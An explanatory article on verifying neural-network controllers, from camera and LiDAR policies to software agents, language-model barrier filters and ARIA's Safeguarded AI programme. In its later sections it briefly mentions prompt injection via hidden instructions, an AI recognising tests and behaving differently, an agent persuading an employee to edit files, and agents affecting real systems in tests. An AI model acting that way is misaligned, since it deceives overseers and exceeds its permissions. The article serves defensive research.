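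The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't cope with low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testing and monitoring should turn unknown hazards into known ones, which the developers can remove or exclude from the ODD. A start at x = 4 is an unknown hazard for the balancing machine until somebody tests it or calculates the threshold of 3.5. For a car in city traffic, testing can't show that no unknown hazards are left, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

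## Can policies that act on camera images and instructions be verified?

A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs. For the balancing machine, an engineer can write the set as |x| ≤ 3.5. For a car that drives by camera, the engineer would need the set of all images that show a pedestrian crossing the road, and no formula separates those pixel values from the rest. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe the same problem for images of a car five metres ahead, which vary with the car's appearance, the weather and the other objects on the road.

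Images also give a policy too many inputs for a verifier to check by splitting their ranges. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each input in half gives four boxes to check for a plant with two state variables, but for the image the number of boxes has more than 59,000 digits.

A common substitute is to take one image and let every pixel vary slightly. Katz, Corso and colleagues point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) that this covers noise but not changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't solve the problem. When camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of a white line change from white to black. A set that lets every pixel change that much contains every possible image, including images with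 no runway.

### Adding an image generator to the policy

Katz and colleagues studied a policy that steers a taxiing Cessna using images from a camera on its wing. They replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator trained to produce the image the camera would record given the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. Two further inputs, each between −1 and 1, represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The generator outputs an 8-by-16 greyscale image, which goes straight into the policy. The combined network has four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixels, so ordinary verifiers can handle it.

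The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centreline within a few seconds, whatever images the generator produces.

But a generator that always produced the same clear picture would make almost any policy easy to verify. Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. This is a sensible check on variety, but it can't reveal conditions that the training images lack. All 10,000 training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, so the proof doesn't cover snow or a different airport.

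The computed sets were also much too wide, partly because the method bounded the state and the steering separately and rounded every result up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues joined the generator, the policy and the dynamics into one network and chained several steps together before rounding. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set was 2.75 times as large as theirs. They also analysed an emergency braking system whose images had 24 times as many pixel values and whose networks included convolutional and transformer layers. The older method could not prove any state of that system safe.

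Both methods let the generator's extra inputs change freely at every step, so the proofs cover runs in which skid marks appear and vanish from one image to the next. This approach is cautious but can cause false alarms.

### Calculating sensor readings from geometry

A laser scanner (LiDAR) is easier to model than a camera because it measures distances, which can be calculated with trigonometry in a building where the wall positions are known. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) used this to verify the F1/10, a small racing car that drives through hallways using only LiDAR.

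If a wall is d metres to the side, a ray at an angle α from the perpendicular returns a distance of d/cos α. If the wall is 0.75 metres away and the car turns by one degree, the reading of a ray that pointed straight at the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre, while that of a ray at 80 degrees changes by almost half a metre. A small uncertainty about the car's heading therefore makes some inputs very uncertain. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases.

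The researchers trained 12 networks that used 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. The car started within a 20-centimetre range, drove for seven seconds and had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls. The verifier proved this for ten of the networks, after cutting the starting range into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres. Each slice took one to six hours on average. With 41 rays, the verifier finished 98 of 100 slices for one network and failed on another, and with 61 rays it proved nothing.

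Ivanov and colleagues then tested the 12 networks in a real hallway with the same dimensions. When they covered most of the shiny surfaces, 109 of 120 runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, only 72 were, and one network with a proof crashed in all ten of its runs. A shiny surface can deflect a laser ray so that the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. The geometric model did not include these deflections, although it predicted more than 90 per cent of the other rays to within five centimetres.

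The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when no reflections occur. In the covered hallway, the ten networks with proofs were safe in 90 per cent of runs, but the two without proofs were safe in 19 of 20 runs. How easily a network could be verified seems more informative. In the uncovered hallway, the seven networks that the verifier could handle in 0.5-centimetre slices were safe in 74 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for the rest. Some of that difference may come from the training algorithm, since six of the seven were trained with the same one.

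An engineer could extend the sensor model to account for missing rays. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but could not train a network to handle the missing rays.

### Measuring the error of the perception network

If no formula describes the sensor, engineers can measure the perception network's error by comparing its state estimates with the true values on held-out data. They then use conformal prediction to calculate a bound on that error. The verifier analyses a plant whose measurements may be wrong by up to that bound, so the proof doesn't involve images.

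Suppose a camera network estimates the balancing machine's lean with an error of at most 0.1 for leans up to 1, and at most 0.6 for larger leans. A proof that uses 0.6 everywhere shows only that the machine ends up within 0.7 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.84 of upright. Since 0.84 is below 1, where the smaller bound applies, a proof that uses both bounds shows that the machine ends up within 0.7 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14 of upright.

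*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this idea to Mountain Car and obtains much smaller reachable sets than with bounds that depend only on time. But a set of possible states may overlap several regions with different bounds, so the verifier has to follow each case. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this by merging cases, which loses some precision but saves computation. It also uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions.

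The proof about the controller then holds with a stated probability, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If the camera network had only daytime data, its estimates might be 3 too low at night. With the balancing machine at a lean of 2, the controller would then push it in the wrong direction, and the lean would pass 3.5 within two steps.

### Safety filters inside a learned world model

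Some failures are hard to describe even with a perfect estimate of the robot's position. If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its bottom, the sweets will spill, and the spill may become unavoidable before the first one falls out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for such cases. It uses a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ learns from labelled images to give failures a negative score. The filter computes the Hamilton–Jacobi value V from these scores and the world model's predictions, and switches to a backup policy when V approaches zero. In one of their simulations, z has 544 components, far too many to compute V on a grid, so the researchers approximated it with reinforcement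 learning.

The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an imitation policy on its own. This is a large improvement on a problem that can't be formulated with the earlier methods, but more than a third of the failures remained. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

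In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training data include no runs in which it enters one of them. The world model predicts that a car entering that region will jump to a safe place outside it, so a filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

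Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not catch the error, because the safe place is familiar. Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the next z from the current z and the action. They measure the disagreement u by taking the uncertainty of the combined prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual ones, which removes ordinary randomness. They then add u to the state and treat a large disagreement as a failure:

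ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. The filter now avoids both known failures and actions whose results it can't predict. The researchers tested it on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall are missing from the training data. They report that the filter detected danger early and chose safe, familiar actions.

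The researchers choose ε by conformal prediction on held-out runs. As with other detectors, this limits false alarms but not missed alarms. Suppose a world model of the balancing machine was trained on leans up to 1 and learned that the lean always halves. From a lean of 4 it predicts 2, while the real next lean is 4.1. A second network that had learned the true equation would predict 4.1, and the difference of 2.1 would trigger the filter. If all the networks had learned to halve the lean, their predictions would match, and the filter would not stop the machine from falling.

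World models can also make specifications easier to write. With Agrawal, Seo and colleagues' *AnySafe* (2025), a user shows the robot an image of what it must avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from similar states. A robot sweeping a table can then avoid an area in one task and collect objects there in the next. The statistical guarantee covers how well the similarity measure matches the user's judgement, but not the error in approximating V, which the researchers assume to be small.

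All of these guarantees depend on a model of the sensor output. Ivanov and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, but the generators, error bounds and world models come from data, so they can be out of distribution at the same time as the policy. If snow covers a runway, the policy receives images unlike any the generator can produce, and the proof still holds only for the generator's images. An engineer could compare real images with the closest generated ones during operation, but this check would be another detector of unfamiliar conditions, with its own threshold and missed alarms.

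### What vision-language-action models add

Verifying a VLA model also requires a set of instructions to check. An engineer can list some paraphrases, but a ten-word instruction with five choices for each word already gives almost ten million sentences, and many may change the meaning. The specification is also hard to write, because "picks up the object that the user named" requires a formula for identifying that object in an image.

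Most VLA models are built from transformer layers, in which attention determines how much each part of the input affects the others. Marzari and colleagues note that attention and its softmax function violate the assumption, common in verifiers, that a network is piecewise linear. Exact methods therefore can't work through a finite list of on/off patterns. Linear bounds still apply, but they are looser because they have to cover products and exponentials. The best verifier in the 2026 competition left many properties unproved for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while OpenVLA has about seven billion.

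Policies with memory pose a separate problem because the same image can lead to different actions. A recurrent network stores its memory in a hidden state, so a verifier has to consider every hidden state that could accompany the current observation. Suppose a version of the balancing policy uses the average of the current and previous leans. If the lean is now 2, the previous lean must have been between 1.08 and 2.25, because pushes never exceed 0.7. The average is therefore above 1, and the policy pushes at its full 0.7. A verifier that also considered a previous lean of −2 would calculate an average of zero and no push, and raise a false alarm.

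Nobody has a practical way to separate possible hidden states from impossible ones in a large network. Marzari and colleagues describe two existing approaches to verifying recurrent policies. One reduces the network to a finite set of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. The other requires known dynamics. Their survey leaves verifying transformers, which use attention to work with histories of varying length, as an open problem.

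In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robot policies in general. Many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the best policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. Early work has applied reachability analysis to these architectures, but Manganaris and colleagues expect further progress to come partly from accepting weaker guarantees.

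Some work uses the word "verification" for weaker checks. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a "runtime verification" system in which a neural network checks a VLA model's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. It takes about 0.18 seconds per decision and let through 2 per cent of invalid actions in a test on LIBERO tasks. The system may be useful as a filter, but it does not prove any property of the policy.

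### Verifying a small part of the policy

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split the policy into two parts and verify only the smaller one. In their design, FEARL, a large model reads the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this list, along with readings from a simple safety sensor such as LiDAR, and chooses the action. The researchers require this action to be safe for every list the large model could output.

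For the balancing machine, suppose a large model outputs a number z between −1 and 1, and a small network adds 0.2z to the usual push. For leans above 1, the push towards upright is then at least 0.5. The machine returns close to upright from any lean below 2.5, whatever value z takes. This safe range is smaller than the original 3.5.

Corsi and colleagues use a statistical tool, ε-ProVe, to find regions of the small network's input space where its actions are safe. They set it so that, with 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

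They prove three bounds, which depend on K, the highest density with which the policy visits any input, compared with visiting all inputs equally often:

share of steps that violate safety ≤ 0.005 × K × certified share

share of steps in the uncertified region ≤ K × uncertified share

loss of reward ≤ T × K × uncertified share × R

where T is the number of steps and R is the highest reward for a run. In the indoor task below, the first bound is 0.4 per cent if K is 1. But as with the earlier bound for testing over a wider range, K can be enormous. It is at least 100 billion if the robot uses only a tenth of the range of each of its 11 LiDAR readings. The third bound is too loose even with K = 1. It allows a loss of about 105 in the indoor task, where a successful run earns at most 1. The bounds give a good reason to enlarge the certified region, but the experiments are better evidence of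 how the system performs.

| Simulated task | Safety sensor | Certified volume | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | Position | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 11 LiDAR rays | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 11 LiDAR rays | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | Position and heading | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

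The shield replaced at most 1.13 per cent of actions. Corsi and colleagues describe its effect on performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks, but success fell by 12 percentage points with SmolVLA, the only off-the-shelf VLA model they tested.

A version of the indoor policy was also tested on a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. The success rate was 61.1 per cent both with and without the shield. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15 per cent.

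FEARL makes the safety guarantee independent of the large model's mistakes, which is an advance over trying to verify billions of parameters. But the guarantee depends entirely on the safety sensor. Its 11 rays are about 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 30 centimetres at one metre, enough to miss a table leg. A shiny wall that deflects the rays, as in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway, would look like open space to both the small network and the shield. Some requirements can't be expressed through such a sensor. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. The robot can't identify a glass cup from LiDAR distances, so the small network would have to rely on the large model for that.

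## Do these methods extend to AI agents that act through software?

Corsi and colleagues made a robot safer by putting a small, checked network between a large model and the motors. Engineers can do something similar for an AI agent that works on a computer. Its core is a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. A surrounding program gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again to get the next command. The agent and the computer therefore form a closed loop.

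A control-theoretic proof about the loop between an AI agent and the software it acts through needs a state, a dynamics model, a bound on disturbances and a specification. Suppose the agent has to tidy the files in a directory called "reports" and must not change any other file on the computer.

### Keeping an agent in one directory

A computer's state is a finite list of bits, and nobody has to estimate it from noisy sensors. A one-terabyte disk has about 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible states, but the specification depends only on n, the number of files outside "reports" that the agent has changed, created or deleted. Let h = −n. At the start h is 0, and the specification is that h never becomes negative. If the computer rejects every command from the agent that would increase n, then h is a barrier certificate, and the proof covers runs of any length.

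The dynamics model is the operating system's own code. It is more exact than any model of a quadrotor, but it can run to millions of lines. This proof needs only the part that decides which program may write to which file, and even that part is easy to get wrong. If it accepts every file path that starts with "reports/", it will accept "reports/../payroll". The two dots mean "go up one level", so the command overwrites a file outside the directory. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years.

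Many of the earlier methods also rely on similar actions having similar effects, which is often false for commands. An agent that deletes "reports/tmp" removes one folder. If it types a space before the slash, it tells the computer to delete all of "reports" and also "/tmp", a folder that other programs use for temporary files. A Lipschitz bound is little help with such commands, and shields are a better fit because they work with discrete states and actions.

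Disturbances to a software agent are harder to bound than the gusts of wind that hit an aircraft. The agent may read a web page or an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection). Ten words can be enough to change what the agent does, so limiting the size of the disturbance is of little use. ARIA's call avoids this problem by assuming that an attacker may already control the agent. It outlines a verified program that gives each agent unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use, and refuses every request without a token. A compromised agent then "can act only with the authority it already holds". As with the runtime filters for aircraft, the proof does not depend on the policy, so it covers any text the model might read, however unfamiliar.

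The agent can still delete every report in its own directory, and it can indirectly change files elsewhere through other programs. If it saves a script in "reports" and a backup program later runs that script with full access to the computer, the script can change the payroll file. To rule this out, the engineer has to include the backup program in the model or stop other programs from running files in that directory.

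"Do no harm to users" is much harder to specify. Suppose one of the reports lists a patient's medicine, and the agent changes the dose from 5 milligrams to 50. The edit is inside the permitted directory, but whether it harms anyone depends on the drug, the patient and whether a nurse notices. For a different patient, the same edit might correct a mistake. So no set of computer states contains exactly the harmful ones. The state would have to include the people who use the files, and nobody knows how to write that down.

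ARIA's call makes a similar distinction in another of its example projects, where every output of an AI system must pass through a fixed series of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks themselves are correct.

### Barrier functions for language

Some researchers train a classifier to recognise harmful text and use its score as a barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes such filters, which remove undesirable words as the model writes. Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue proposed an early one in 2024. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes from the text so far. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies it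 to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens.

| Method | State | What the filter changes | What is learned | What is guaranteed, under the method's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | The text so far | The choice of next word | A classifier of texts | The classifier's score stays acceptable |
| Tran and colleagues | The hidden state at one layer | The hidden state | A classifier of hidden states | Each correction steers towards the region labelled safe |
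| Singh and colleagues | The embeddings of all tokens | The first token's embedding | A toxicity classifier | The last token's score stays a set distance below the limit |

The word filter has the simplest dynamics, because adding a word to a text has a known result. Suppose the classifier gives acceptable texts a positive score, and the filter requires each new word to keep at least half of the current score. If the text so far scores 0.4, the filter removes every word that would take the score below 0.2. The score can then never become negative, as long as at least one word remains.

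Hidden states have no such simple rule, so Tran and colleagues assume that, over one step, the state moves exactly as the filter specifies. Suppose the hidden state is a single number z and the barrier is 1 − z. If z is 0.8 and the model is about to move it to 1.3, the barrier would fall to −0.3. With the filter's strength set to 1, the smallest change that meets its condition is a step of −0.3 instead of +0.5, which puts z at 0.5. The program can enforce this step because it overwrites the hidden state. But the next hidden state also depends on which token the model outputs and how its layers process that token, so the one-step assumption does not predict it.

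The training labels are coarse too, because every token in a response inherits that response's single label, safe or unsafe. When an unsafe answer opens with a harmless sentence, the hidden states from that sentence are therefore used as unsafe examples. Tran and colleagues report that the filter substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four families of models, but they say the guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property.

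Singh and colleagues deal with a different weakness. An earlier filter kept the toxicity score from crossing its limit but let it come arbitrarily close, where a small error could push it over. They add a function that grows without bound as the score approaches a safety margin:

V = log[h/(h − ε)]

where h is the distance to the limit and ε is the margin. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at a distance of 0.3 and 2.4 at a distance of 0.11. By limiting V, the filter keeps h above the margin. If the target distance is 0.2, a run that starts at 0.15 never gets closer than 0.15 and moves back towards 0.2, provided that it also starts with a suitable rate of change.

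The proof applies to an idealised network whose layers form a continuum, with depth treated as time. It ignores rounding and random token sampling, and it allows changes of any size to the first embedding. The classifier must also be smooth, though the filter can use a smooth substitute if it isn't. If the two classifiers differ by up to 0.03, a margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.07. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a small transformer and state that their guarantees do not cover deployed language models.

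Reachability analysis has also been applied to language models. In 2025, Sathwik Karnik and Somil Bansal, one of the developers of DeepReach, trained a network to estimate from a model's hidden state whether the rest of an answer will become unsafe, so that a filter can act before the first harmful word appears. As with DeepReach, the result is a learned estimate, not a proof.

All of these methods use a classifier's score as a substitute for harm, and the classifier has its own training distribution. It may give a good score to a request in a rare language or a simple code because its training data contained nothing similar. Toxicity is also a poor measure of what an agent does, since a command that overwrites a payroll file contains no offensive words.

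### A proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to give advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or another checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model.

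These components closely match the parts of a guarantee for a controller, but the proposal would have them cover far more. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible. It should also handle uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. The specification should reflect the risks that a society has decided to accept, ideally through collective deliberation.

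The guarantee can be an absolute proof, but a sound upper limit on the probability of harm would also qualify, as would an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence for the most capable systems. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Powerful AI may change the conditions in which it operates, so developers should assume that the distribution will shift. As evidence for the value of theory, they point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison is more helpful for systems whose loads and materials engineers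 can measure than for the agent that edits medical reports, because nobody has an equivalent theory of how readers will respond.

### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of symbolic rules that a program could use to derive what will happen. Even with such rules, a proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody can collect that data for a city or a human body.

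Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and that it can use wide bounds where knowledge is poor. This answers the objection for the directory task, where the model can ignore everything except access to files. For "do no harm to users", wide bounds would include almost any reaction to almost any edit, so the verifier could approve only an agent that did nothing.

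The specification may be even harder to write. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals requiring proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise. They suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications, possibly learned from data. A narrow definition can work well, as it does for aircraft collisions, but a learned specification has the same weakness as the barrier functions for language, because the proof is only as reliable as the classifier.

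A third objection is that a proof is irrelevant if its assumptions are false. The directory proof doesn't cover an agent that persuades an employee to edit the payroll file for it. ARIA's call excludes such manipulation, along with misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and leaks through physical hardware. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, manipulation or compromised suppliers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs wouldn't prevent most of that cost. Developers can also be wrong about where an agent is running. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions security incidents in 2026 during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and laboratories disclosed that agents in some misconfigured tests had affected real systems.

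Proponents of verification can fairly reply that testing also depends on assumptions, usually stronger ones. This is a reason to combine verification with testing. ARIA's own call funds a separate team to attack the verified systems, because the specification may be incomplete and the assumptions may fail in use.

The effort required used to be a strong argument against formal proofs. That argument is getting weaker because an AI system can do the slow work of searching for a proof, which a small trusted program then checks. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. These proofs are about ordinary code that the models wrote, not about the models. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it is no substitute for work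 on AI safety, and that a plan to build only such tools instead of generally capable AI would not be competitive.

### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. He wanted to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees and still be valuable in areas such as energy. He also hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

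In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a planned round of machine-learning research because frontier AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the research was meant to develop. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, says in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

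ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the original plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. This matters because a gatekeeper has little effect if people can use the same model without one.

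The agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Under the call, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers have a week to try to break it, and everyone spends another week on the results before choosing the next target. The work is due to finish in late 2027.

This is a narrower goal than guaranteeing what an advanced AI does in the world, but the researchers can write down a state and a dynamics model for software. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems in which a verified monitor and backup supervise a main controller. ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* theory projects also includes SAINT, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, which aims to formally certify AI agents in the world.
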